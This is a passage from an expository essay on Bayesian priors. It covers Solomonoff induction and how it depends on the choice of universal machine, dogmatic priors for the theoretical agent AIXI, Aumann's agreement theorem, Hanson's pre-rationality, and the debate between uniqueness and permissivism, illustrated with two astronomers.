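His remedy is to divide the planets into two groups that may differ in how common life is but not in how common confounders are. If many more planets in one group show the signal, confounders alone can't easily explain the difference. With 12 planets in each group and flat priors on all three unknowns, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of results (24%) give strong evidence for life. With 76 planets in total, at least half of the possible pairs do. These figures count every pair equally, but the pairs aren't equally probable under the priors, so the figures are not the chance that a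 survey will succeed.

The method fails if life is equally common in both groups, and it misleads if the confounders are more common in one group than the other. Kipping suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, where liquid water could exist, with planets that have a neighbour there, since life might spread between neighbours. He admits that any physical difference used to separate the groups might also change their chemistry. Two astronomers who adopt this plan would still have to agree that the confounders are equally common in both groups, but they can investigate that claim by studying planets.

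## Two observers who describe the world in different programming languages

The astronomers who studied the origin of life had to decide whether to put the noninformative prior on the rate, its logarithm, the average wait or the share of planets. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a single prior for all prediction problems. An observer writes each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data it predicts, and gives more credence to shorter programs. She doesn't have to choose a partition or a parametrisation, but she does have to choose a programming language, and another observer may choose a different one.

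### Weighing programs by length

Any recorded data can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. The observer first picks a universal machine, a computer that can do whatever any other computer can if it has the right program. Programs are also strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends.

A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability that tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. The universal prior gives a string *x* the total weight of the programs that print it:

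P(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The shortest program that prints a given output contributes the most to that output's weight, and that program's length is called the output's Kolmogorov complexity. A program can also calculate probabilities, so the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time has a length and a weight too.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that the weights follow from a kind of indifference. Suppose every string of a million bits is equally likely to be the program behind the data, and the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program. Any particular 10-bit program then has a probability of 1/1,024, because one string in 1,024 begins with it. Shorter programs are more probable because more strings begin with them.

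Suppose two observers have different machines and, for simplicity, consider only three programs.

| Output | First observer's program | Weight | Second observer's program | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111111… | 10 | 1/4 | 1110 | 1/16 |
| 101010… | 110 | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 110110… | 1110 | 1/16 | 10 | 1/4 |

Both observers see the data 11, which rules out the middle row. The first gives another 1 a probability of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/16), or 0.8, while the second gives it 0.2. They have the same evidence and follow the same rule, but they disagree because the hypothesis with the shorter program on one machine has the longer program on the other.

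### What a translator costs

Two real universal machines, A and B, can imitate each other, which limits how far their priors can differ. Young (2026) proves the main inequality in two lines in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

1. Because B is universal, it has a translating program of some length *c*. If B reads the translator and then any program for A, it prints what A would print.
2. So every program of ℓ bits for A has a counterpart of ℓ + *c* bits for B, with the same output.
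3. The counterpart's weight is 2^(−*c*) times the original's. Adding up all the programs for a hypothesis, B's prior for it is at least 2^(−*c*) times A's.
4. A also has a translator for B, of length *d*, so A's prior is at least 2^(−*d*) times B's.

The two priors for any hypothesis therefore differ by at most a constant factor, 2^*c* in one direction and 2^*d* in the other. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by up to the product of these factors, 2^(*c*+*d*).

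| Length of each translator | Largest factor between the priors for one hypothesis | Largest factor between the odds on two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | 16 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

If the translators between their languages are 10 bits long, one observer could think a hypothesis 1,024 times as probable as its rival while the other thinks the rival 1,024 times as probable. A translator between two ordinary programming languages is usually much longer than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen typed characters. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which concerns neural networks trained to imitate this kind of prediction, derives the same bound for the ratio of two normalised priors and notes that such constants may be large.

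The constant matters less as data accumulate, because it stays fixed while the evidence grows. Suppose one hypothesis is that the data are all 1s and the other is that they come from a fair coin. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. An observer who starts at 1,024 to 1 against it reaches even odds after ten 1s, and about a million to one in favour after thirty. A second observer who starts at 1,024 to 1 in favour reaches about a trillion to one after thirty. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but both are practically certain. If the translators were 100 bits long, the first observer might need a hundred 1s to reach even odds.

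This reasoning fixes the two machines first and then lets the data grow. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix the data first, a suitable choice of machines can give the ratio of the two priors any value. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string *s*, an ordinary machine gives *s* a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). We can then build a second machine that prints *s* if it first reads a 0, and behaves like the ordinary machine after reading a 1. The second machine is also universal, with a translator only one bit long, but it gives *s* a probability above 1/2.

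### The case for calling it objective

Hutter's best argument is that the prior limits how many mistakes an observer can make. Suppose some program of *K* bits prints everything she will ever see. Her prior then gives the data up to any point a probability of at least 2^(−*K*). This probability is the product of the probabilities she gives to each bit as it arrives. Whenever she gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so she can do this at most *K* times. If the program has 100 bits, she makes at most 100 such mistakes, even if the data never end. A colleague whose machine needs a 10-bit translator to run the program makes at most 110.

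Hutter proves a similar bound for data that are partly random. The expected squared distance between the observer's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all predictions, is at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. No other prior that a short program can compute has a bound better by more than a constant.

The universal prior also lets observers confirm laws. The flat prior on a coin's bias gave "always heads" a probability of zero, but the universal prior gives it a positive probability because a short program can generate it. After *n* sunrises, the probability that the sun fails to rise next is roughly 2^(−*K*(*n*)), where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *n*. Because a short program can print 2²⁰, the observer considers a failure more likely on day 1,048,576 than on a typical day near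 it. Hutter admits that this looks strange but finds it "not completely absurd", since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000.

His claim about parametrisation depends on the same kind of translation. A program that calculates the side of a cube needs only a few more bits to print the volume, so the shortest description of the volume is about as long as that of the side. An observer who applies the rule to volumes therefore gets the same prior, within a constant factor, as one who applies it to sides and converts the result. Hutter proves this for every transformation that a short program can carry out, including those that merge several alternatives into one, such as "planets but no life" and "no planets" into "no life".

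But agreement "within a constant factor" still allows large differences. In the cube factory, flat priors on side, area and volume gave answers that differed by a factor of at most four, or two bits. The answers for the wine and water differed by a factor of only 1.5. If we ignore factors of 1,024, there was no disagreement in either case to begin with. Hutter's result rules out the unlimited differences that a strange enough parametrisation can produce, but it gives two observers no reason to assign the same probability in the cube factory.

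### Machines that mislead an agent

Predictions from different machines converge if a computable process generates the data, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that actions need not converge. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, which has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

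Suppose such an agent can press a left or a right button each day, and the left one pays 0.5. Leike and Hutter's method lets us build a universal machine on which a very short program describes a world exactly like the ordinary one, except that pressing the right button once permanently ends all rewards. An agent with this machine presses left. Her observations fit both worlds equally well, so they never lower her credence that the right button ends all rewards, and she never presses it, however much it would pay. An agent with a more ordinary machine might press it on the first day.

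Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they show that one exists for any strategy a computer can follow. The agent keeps to the strategy as long as she expects it to earn more than some small amount ε. In a game that pays 1 for each bit predicted correctly, an agent with such a prior can keep following a strategy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. An agent who cares only about the next reward avoids this problem.

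The translator that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine is only about log₂(1/ε) bits long, or 10 bits if ε is 1/1,000. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the strategy, but that description is short if the strategy is "always press left".

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural. One could exclude them by requiring short translators to and from a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", although adding a separate drive to explore would help the agent.

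So years of shared experience can make two observers' predictions converge, while they still disagree about the results of actions neither has tried.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine is special, the observers might average over all of them, much as one can average over ways of throwing a stick at Bertrand's circle. Müller tried this in 2010. He wanted to give little weight to contrived machines, such as the one that prints *s*, and noticed that they are hard to imitate. An ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate that one, whereas the contrived machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine.

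He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. The bits it has read so far may form a translator that makes it treat the remaining input as a different machine would, so the process moves from machine to machine. If the share of time it spent at each machine converged, those shares would be natural weights, independent of the starting machine.

Müller proved that the shares never settle. He constructed an endless series of universal machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the series. A process that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. The shares do settle within some smaller sets of machines, but then they also settle within the set we get by renaming all the outputs, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. Observers have to encode the world in strings, and no encoding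 is more natural than its renamed version. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

Young's result supports the same conclusion. He proves that a weighted average of all the universal priors is itself the universal prior of some machine, as long as the weights are positive and a computer can approximate them from below. Any machine's prior is also such an average, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

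### Is simplicity doing the work?

Supporters often say the universal prior justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. That would give the two observers a reason to adopt the prior. Sterkenburg doubts the connection. He and others have shown that we can feed a universal machine tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one, or bits from many other distributions, and still get the same class of priors. Programs of equal length then no longer have equal weights, and shorter programs need not correspond as closely to higher probabilities.

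The proof of the error bound requires only that the true hypothesis have positive weight, so it does not depend on simplicity either. Any rule that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis meets this requirement. Sterkenburg adds that "simple" is always relative to some way of describing things, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), he defends a preference for simplicity on other grounds, but that justification is relative to the chosen model.

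No computer can calculate the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable rule that predicts bits, we can build a sequence in which each bit is one to which the rule gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can print this sequence by running the rule, but the rule will never learn to predict it. So no computable rule can learn every computable sequence. The universal prior can, so it is not computable.

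Observers can therefore only approximate the prior. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that this undermines the usual answer to the problem of choosing a machine, which is that different observers' predictions will converge. Convergence is guaranteed only for the uncomputable prior, and two computable approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg shows that any computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine, which makes the problem worse.

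### Agreeing on a machine

Recent defenders have offered two replies. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone settle on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough that people would pick it without consulting each other. Each person could still write programs in a favourite language and treat its interpreter as background information. The constants in the theorems then stay small and the same for everybody.

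But this is agreement by convention, and someone who learned computing from a different textbook might find another machine just as obvious. Treating the interpreter as background information doesn't remove the difference either, since two people with different interpreters then have different background information.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory of Müller's in which universal priors give the objective chances of a person's next experience. In this theory, a statement counts as a statistical claim only if it holds whichever universal machine one fixes before the data come in. Two observers who follow this rule will never contradict each other, but they will be unable to answer most short-run questions, because almost any answer is supported by some universal machine.

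### Sunrises and Sirius

How much the observers agree therefore depends on how much evidence bears on the question. They will agree that the sun will almost certainly rise tomorrow. Suppose a 100-bit program on the first observer's machine prints an endless run of sunrises, and the second observer's machine needs a 100-bit translator to run it. Over Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises, the average daily probability that the sun fails to rise is at most 1 in 26,000 for the first observer and 1 in 13,000 for the second.

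The question of life around Sirius is different because there is no long series of similar cases. Hutter accepts that predictions from short strings of data "can be arbitrary", and recommends putting all our scientific knowledge in front of them to make them long. This helps if the knowledge favours one answer over the other. But hypotheses that fit all of that knowledge equally well keep their original odds, however much of it there is, as the two hypotheses about swans did in Raleigh.

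Relevant evidence may still be too weak to bring the observers into agreement. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, the early start of life on Earth favoured a high rate of abiogenesis over a very low one by 15 to 1, or slightly less than four bits. But two observers whose machines need 10-bit translators can start as much as 20 bits apart.

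## Two astronomers with the same data and different priors

Observers with different universal machines start from different priors, and neither machine is a mistake. Economists and philosophers have asked more generally whether two people who know the same things and obey the laws of probability can have different priors and both be rational.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed, and so finite. Both know the same relevant data and try to reason by Bayes's rule, so they attribute their disagreement to different priors. Call them Anna and Ben, and suppose a new telescope gives them evidence that is three times as likely if the universe is open as if it is closed.

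| | Prior for "open" | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

Both now give an open universe a higher probability than they did before, but Anna is nearly certain of it, while Ben still thinks the universe is probably closed. More data could bring them to agree, as more tosses did for the observers of the coin. But they can observe only one universe, so they may never have enough data for that.

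### Harsanyi's doctrine

According to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people "who have always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for holding different credences. Aumann points out that this amounts to assuming a common prior, a single prior from which everyone's credences derive. If Harsanyi is right, Anna and Ben can't both be rational unless one of them has information that the other lacks.

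Economists accept that utilities, the numbers that measure how much someone values an outcome, differ from person to person, but most economic models of information assume a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists have not accepted personal probabilities in the same way, given that Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices.

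Choices alone can't separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Someone who maximises expected utility weighs each outcome by its probability multiplied by its utility. Anna could therefore replace her credence of 0.9 with 0.5 and still make the same choices, provided she multiplied her utilities by 1.8 for every outcome in an open universe and by 0.2 for every outcome in a closed one. Hanson notes in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that if we are free to adjust utilities in this way, we can assume common priors without loss of generality, but we can equally assume different priors. He doesn't think we are free to adjust them, because thinking an event unlikely is different from thinking that it matters little what happens if it occurs.

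### What Aumann proved

Under Aumann's theorem, two people with the same prior have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, even if the two people have different information. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

Aumann used an example with four equally likely states to show that people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In a card-game version, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Anna and Ben want to know whether the card is either the 1 or the 4, and both start by giving each card a probability of 1/4. The dealer tells Anna only whether the card is in the low pair (1 or 2) or the high pair (3 or 4), and tells Ben only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules. Suppose the card is the 1.

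Anna knows that the card is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Anna can work out Ben's credence because she knows that the card isn't the 4. Ben can work out hers because it would be 1/2 for either pair. So each knows the other's credence, and the two credences differ. But Ben's credence is not common knowledge. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, in which case Anna would think that it might be the 4 and that Ben might therefore be certain.

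If they announce their credences, they soon agree.

1. Ben says 1/3. Anna would have heard "1" if the card were the 4, so both can now treat the 4 as publicly ruled out.
2. Anna says that she is still at 1/2. If the card were the 3, she would now know it and would have said 0, so Ben can rule out the 3.
3. Ben is left with the 1 and the 2, and moves to 1/2.

The proof of the theorem starts with all the possibilities that remain when the posteriors are common knowledge. Anna's information divides them into groups, and her posterior is the same in every group, so the event has that probability across all of them. Ben's information divides the same possibilities differently, but by the same reasoning the event has his posterior probability across all of them. Anna and Ben share a prior, which gives the event only one probability across these possibilities, so their posteriors are equal.

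The last step fails if Anna and Ben have different priors. The theorem assumes a common prior and gives no reason to have one. Anna and Ben can know each other's priors and data completely. When Ben says 0.25, Anna learns nothing about the universe, because she could have calculated that number herself. However long they talk, neither has a reason to change their probability.

Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. He also observed that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are in effect exchanging information, but not if they differ in their "innate" priors.

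### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. The two people must commonly know

- which prior they share,
- that each of them updates by Bayes's rule,
- that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and
- that each of them updates only on true propositions.

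Lederman weakens each of these in turn. He gives six examples in which people share a prior, update correctly on truths, and have common knowledge of each other's credences, but still disagree.

A version of Aumann's coin example shows why it matters whether people know which prior they share. Anna and Ben both have a flat prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses the coin once in private. Anna sees heads and Ben sees tails, so by the rule of succession their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other started from the flat prior, each can infer the other's toss from the announced credence, and both move to 1/2.

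Suppose instead that Anna thinks Ben may have started out pessimistic about heads, with a prior density proportional to (1 − θ)³. Someone with that prior who saw heads would also announce 1/3. If Anna thinks Ben would have said 1/3 whichever way his coin fell, she learns nothing from his announcement. She gives a probability of 1/3 to his having seen tails, which would make her estimate 1/2, and 2/3 to his having seen heads, which would make it 3/4. The weighted average is 2/3, the estimate she already had. If Ben has a matching doubt about Anna, their estimates stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however often they talk, although they started from the same prior.

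Lederman defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence justifies exactly one credence in a proposition. His opponents argue that if there were one right prior, rational people would share it, and by Aumann's theorem they could not openly disagree. Yet scientists have openly disagreed for decades, in person and in print, without seeming irrational. Lederman replies that people may all have the right prior even if it isn't common knowledge which prior that is.

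This reply doesn't cover the two astronomers, because it relies on people having different information. Two people who apply Bayes's rule to the same prior and the same total evidence must reach the same posterior, whatever they know about each other. If uniqueness is true and Anna and Ben have the same evidence, at least one of them is less than fully rational. But Lederman's distinction matters for observers who cannot confer, because there might be one right prior that no one can identify.

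He also describes a more modest view, in which only a particular group shares a prior, and only about a particular subject. For example, scientists with a similar education may have the same prior about their field by the end of their training. Two of them could then agree without communicating because they had been taught alike.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson defends common priors without claiming to know which prior is right. His argument starts from the origins of priors, and he cites an example from William Talbott. If you are strongly convinced that fleas sing, and then learn that an experimenter physically adjusted your brain to give you odd beliefs, it would seem irrational to keep the conviction.

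Standard Bayesian models have no room for this kind of reasoning, because they treat everyone's prior as fixed and commonly known. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier version of each person who does not yet know which priors people will receive. This "pre-agent" has a pre-prior, which is a distribution of credence over combinations of ways the world might be and priors that people might have. He requires that when we condition Anna's pre-prior on the fact that she and Ben received certain priors, we get Anna's prior:

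q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here E is any event, q is Anna's pre-prior, p₁ is her prior and p₂ is Ben's. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. It applies to every assignment of priors that the pre-agent considers possible, not just the actual one.

Suppose Anna's pre-agent thinks there are two equally likely assignments of priors. In one, Anna gives an open universe a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. In the other, their priors are swapped.

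1. By Hanson's condition, the probability of an open universe is 0.9 given the actual assignment and 0.1 given the swapped one.
2. The average is 1/2, so the pre-agent gives an open universe a probability of 1/2.
3. By Bayes's rule, the actual assignment has a probability of 0.9 if the universe is open and 0.1 if it is closed.

Anna must therefore believe that she was nine times as likely to receive the high credence if the universe is open as if it is closed. If Ben's pre-agent considers the same two assignments equally likely, Ben must believe that the actual assignment was nine times as likely if the universe is closed as if it is open. Each has to think that the process behind their own prior tracked the size of the universe, and that the other's prior carries no further information about it.

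If Anna thinks instead that nature was equally likely to swap the priors whatever the universe is like, the swap gives her no evidence about the universe. Her probability of an open universe must then be the same under both assignments, so it can't be 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. She therefore can't combine this belief with a prior that differs from Ben's.

Hanson thinks ordinary science supports the symmetrical view of origins. If a gene made people optimistic, a brother and a sister would have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither would be more likely to get it when optimism was justified. He says much the same about children who pick up attitudes from the adults around them. A tendency shared by the whole species might pass his test, but it could not explain why two humans differ. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* he says that a person with an unusual prior has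 to believe "my prior had special origins".

### Credences about where credences come from

Nobody has ever held credences without knowing what their own prior would be. Hanson accepts this and calls the pre-agent's beliefs counterfactual. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* asks why a condition on credences that no real person has should persuade anyone. A pre-agent also couldn't know about genetics, because people learn about it during their lives. Hanson solves this smaller problem by conditioning both the pre-prior and the prior on the same background information.

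The pre-priors may also differ, since Hanson requires each person's prior to match their own pre-prior but doesn't require the pre-priors to match each other. Ben may think that his teachers were unusually good judges of the universe, and Anna may think the same of hers. Hanson's argument doesn't settle this dispute. But the dispute is now about their teachers rather than the size of the universe, and Anna and Ben may be able to investigate it by comparing how well the two sets of teachers have done on questions that observation has since answered.

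*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a harder problem, which Wei Dai raised with the example of a robot. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on later tosses. The robot knows this, and knows that the programmer's toss is no evidence about the later ones. It obeys the laws of probability but fails Hanson's condition. Dai complained that it isn't clear from the condition how such an agent should change. Consulting its prior won't help the robot, because a robot that starts at 2/3 considers 2/3 correct. Hanson answered that he was proposing one more constraint on rational belief and could not be expected to supply a complete method for becoming rational.

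*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot in Dai's example, and compares it with a robot whose beliefs a cosmic ray has altered. We could design the damaged robot to repair itself by returning to its earlier beliefs when it learns of the damage. But Dai's robot never had another prior to return to, and neither did Anna or Ben.

In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai also worries that the argument proves too much. If we should treat our priors as accidents and correct for them, perhaps we should do the same with our values, and then everyone should want the same things. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, which doesn't change when we do, while values are about us. This seems a good reason to treat them differently, though Dai doubts that this is exactly what separates them.

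Dai's suggestion for how the robot might escape its predicament is more useful for isolated observers. The programmer could have built either of two versions of the robot but built only one, so the two can't communicate. But each version can see that the other is its mirror image, with heads and tails exchanged. It can infer that if it moved to 1/2, the other would have done the same, but it can't infer this for any other number.

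Anna and Ben could reason in the same way if they knew that their priors were 0.9 and 0.1. Each would move to 1/2, then update to 0.75 on the telescope's evidence. But if Ben's prior were 0.2, their priors would no longer be symmetric about 1/2. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55, while averaging their log odds gives 0.6, and symmetry doesn't favour either method. Observers who have never conferred also don't know each other's priors, so they can't calculate a midpoint.

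### Uniqueness and permissivism

Hanson argues that priors should be the same, but doesn't specify what they should be. Defenders of uniqueness think the evidence determines what to believe, while permissivists think it sometimes leaves a choice.

Much of the current debate responds to Roger White's 2005 article "Epistemic Permissiveness". White asked what would be wrong with taking a pill that gives you one of two opposite beliefs at random, if the evidence permits both. Weighing the evidence would seem no more likely to lead you to the truth than taking the pill.

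Anna can reply that she expects the pill to make her much less accurate. If we again measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, she expects an inaccuracy of 0.03 from her own credence of 0.96, and 0.29 from a pill that gives her either 0.96 or 0.25 with equal chances. Ben can make the same reply, since he expects 0.19 from his own credence and 0.44 from the pill. So neither has any reason to take the pill, even if both credences are permissible. But each calculation starts from the astronomer's own prior, which is what they disagree about, so it can't persuade the other.

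In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Christopher Meacham shows that for a Bayesian, uniqueness combines two claims:

- **Agent Uniqueness.** For any person, only one prior is permissible.
- **Permission Parity.** The same priors are permissible for everyone.

If only Agent Uniqueness is true, rationality may require Anna to start at 0.9 and Ben to start at 0.1. If only Permission Parity is true, both may be free to choose either value, and they may choose differently. Isolated observers can count on agreement only if both claims are true.

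Meacham considers intuitions on each side. It is hard to believe that rationality requires a mind that has just come into existence, with no evidence at all, to have one particular credence that several thousand chickens are nearby. On the other hand, anyone who has seen only green emeralds surely ought to think it more likely that all emeralds are green than that all are grue. But this intuition counts only against the extreme view that every coherent prior is permissible. Lewis's principle that credences should match known chances also rules out that view, but it too permits many priors.

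Meacham thinks that singling out one prior requires something like a strong principle of indifference, which is why most defenders of uniqueness have adopted one. They therefore also face its problems with partition and parametrisation. Meacham finds the general considerations for and against uniqueness largely inconclusive, and rejects White's arguments against permissivism.

*Plausible Permissivism* considers the usual arguments for uniqueness, including the hope of consensus and the worry that arbitrary influences would shape our beliefs, and concludes that each either misunderstands permissivism or assumes what it needs to prove. The worry about arbitrary influences is stronger than that, because Hanson's version requires only that one person's beliefs fit together and doesn't assume that the evidence supports a single credence.

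Some philosophers accept that two people with the same evidence can rationally hold different beliefs, but deny that one person can have a choice between those beliefs. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) argues that this position is hard to maintain. In one of its arguments, Anna compares a simple theory with a more precise one and finds neither better overall. If the two were exactly equal, making the simple theory slightly simpler would make it the better one. But she may still find neither better, which suggests that simplicity and precision have no common scale. This can happen in one person's judgment just as it can between two people.

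If this is right, permissivists can't avoid the charge of arbitrariness by saying that each astronomer has a single right answer of her own. But a Bayesian can allow a choice only of the prior. Once Anna has a prior of 0.9, under any version of Bayesianism she must update to 0.96 on the evidence.

### Indifference as a form of uniqueness

*A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (Novack 2010) found a close link between uniqueness and the principle of indifference. Novack states the principle without numbers, saying that if you have no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, you ought not to lean towards either. His version of uniqueness says that for any two incompatible propositions A and B, your reasons always require exactly one of three attitudes: leaning towards A, towards B, or towards neither.

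He also assumes what he calls Anticoercion, which says that balanced reasons never oblige you to lean towards one side. This is hard to deny, because "reasons" here includes everything relevant to what you should believe. If they obliged you to lean towards A, they would not be balanced. The proof then works in both directions.

1. Suppose uniqueness is true and your reasons are balanced. Exactly one attitude is required, and by Anticoercion it isn't a lean. So you must lean towards neither, as the principle of indifference says.
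2. Suppose instead that the principle of indifference is true. If your reasons are balanced, you must lean towards neither. If they favour one proposition, you must lean towards that one. So exactly one attitude is required in every case, as uniqueness says.

Anyone who accepts Anticoercion and thinks that the partition problem refutes indifference must therefore also reject uniqueness. Novack adds an assumption he calls Evenhandedness, that balanced reasons permit a lean towards A whenever they permit a lean towards B. On that assumption, if indifference fails, reasons sometimes permit a lean in either direction. So the puzzle about life around Sirius would also be an argument for permissivism.

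Novack keeps the principle and gives up the requirement that beliefs behave like probabilities. Like Eva, he denies that indifference is transitive. To defend his view, he imagines a stranger who is thinking of two propositions, P and Q, and tells you only that they can't both be true and may both be false. You have no reason to lean between P and not-P, or between Q and not-Q, even though not-P is true whenever Q is, and not-Q is true whenever P is. Nobody can object that one way of describing the possibilities is more natural, because you don't know what the propositions are.

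Novack's equivalence implies less about Anna and Ben than it seems to. His version of uniqueness fixes only the direction in which a person leans, so it would allow a credence of either 0.6 or 0.96 in an open universe. He also says that his theses concern single agents and imply nothing about two people with the same evidence. If we add that the same attitudes are permissible for everyone, Anna and Ben can't both be right, since they lean in opposite directions. But if Ben is the one in error, he can satisfy the requirement by moving from 0.25 to 0.51, and he and Anna will still be far apart.

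### Jeffreys changes his mind

Harold Jeffreys held both kinds of view at different times, and Kass and Wasserman trace the change through successive editions of his books. In *Scientific Inference* (1931), he wrote that on given data a proposition has "one and only one probability", and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong", just as they might be wrong in logic. He wrote something similar in the first edition of *Theory of Probability* (1939).

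Jeffreys altered that passage in the 1948 edition, adding the reference to the International Research Council. In 1955 he wrote that there might be many equally good methods, and that scientists could then choose between them "by international agreement". When he revised *Scientific Inference* in 1957, he dropped the claim that each proposition has only one probability on given data. In 1931 he would have told Anna and Ben that at least one of them was wrong. By 1955 he might have suggested that they settle on a prior by agreement.

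Jeffreys did not become a subjectivist. He still thought that unequal priors for two hypotheses express confidence in one of them and need a definite reason. He also kept looking for the best rule for each kind of problem, and expected his principles to lead to a unique choice in some cases. When Savage said that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that conventional rules are enough.

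His comparison with units of measurement is only partly convincing. Two people who measure a table in metres and in feet can convert each other's results and agree on its length. But no conversion turns Anna's 0.96 into Ben's 0.25, and the two would accept different bets and might build different telescopes. The comparison works best when there is so much data that any reasonable prior gives nearly the same posterior, but that is also when a convention is least needed.

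### A convention that nobody can negotiate

Observers who cannot communicate can't meet to agree on a prior. Unless they learned the same convention beforehand, each has to look for a Schelling point, as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station.

The economist Cyril Hédoin has proposed explaining the common prior by symmetric reasoning, in which, roughly, each person assumes the other draws the same conclusions from the shared facts as she does. If two people do reason alike, this explains how they can agree without talking. But Anna and Ben could each assume this and be wrong. Anna would expect Ben to start at 0.9, Ben would expect Anna to start at 0.1, and neither would find out if they never talked.

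A guess about what the other person will choose is also the wrong kind of reason for a credence. At the railway station, the only aim is to meet. But Anna wants to know whether the universe is open, and the fact that Ben would probably choose 1/2 is not evidence about that. She could agree to write 1/2 in a joint report and still bet as though the probability were 0.9.

Even 1/2 is obvious only to someone who thinks of two alternatives. Cosmologists also consider a flat universe, which lies on the boundary between open and closed, and an astronomer who lists all three might find 1/3 just as obvious. If the telescope's evidence is three times as likely in an open universe as in a closed or flat one, an astronomer who started at 1/2 would move to 0.75, and one who started at 1/3 would move to 0.6.

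### Is the principle part of what they know?

The agreement argument treats having the same information and recognising the same principle as separate premises. A defender could combine them by saying that two people who follow different principles don't know the same things. Whether this is plausible depends on what a principle for choosing priors is.

If the rule for choosing a prior is a truth about evidence, as Jeffreys believed in 1931, then someone who doesn't recognise it lacks knowledge, like someone who hasn't learned a theorem. Isolated observers who both knew the rule would agree. Each of them could find the proof of a theorem alone, but nobody has produced a proof that picks out a single prior for the size of the universe.

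If the principle is a convention, knowing it means knowing a fact about a group of people. Anna may know that her colleagues use one rule, and Ben may know that his colleagues use another. If each learned the other group's rule, they would have the same knowledge but would still have to choose between the two rules.

The principle may also express an attitude, such as the wish to avoid large losses, which Williamson and Pettigrew appealed to, or the willingness to draw conclusions quickly, which Bradley described. Two people can know everything about each other's attitudes and still not share them.

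Anna and Ben could still choose different priors even if someone they trust completely told them that the principle of indifference is correct, because one might apply it to two alternatives and the other to three. More detailed instructions could prevent this, but only by in effect specifying which prior to use.
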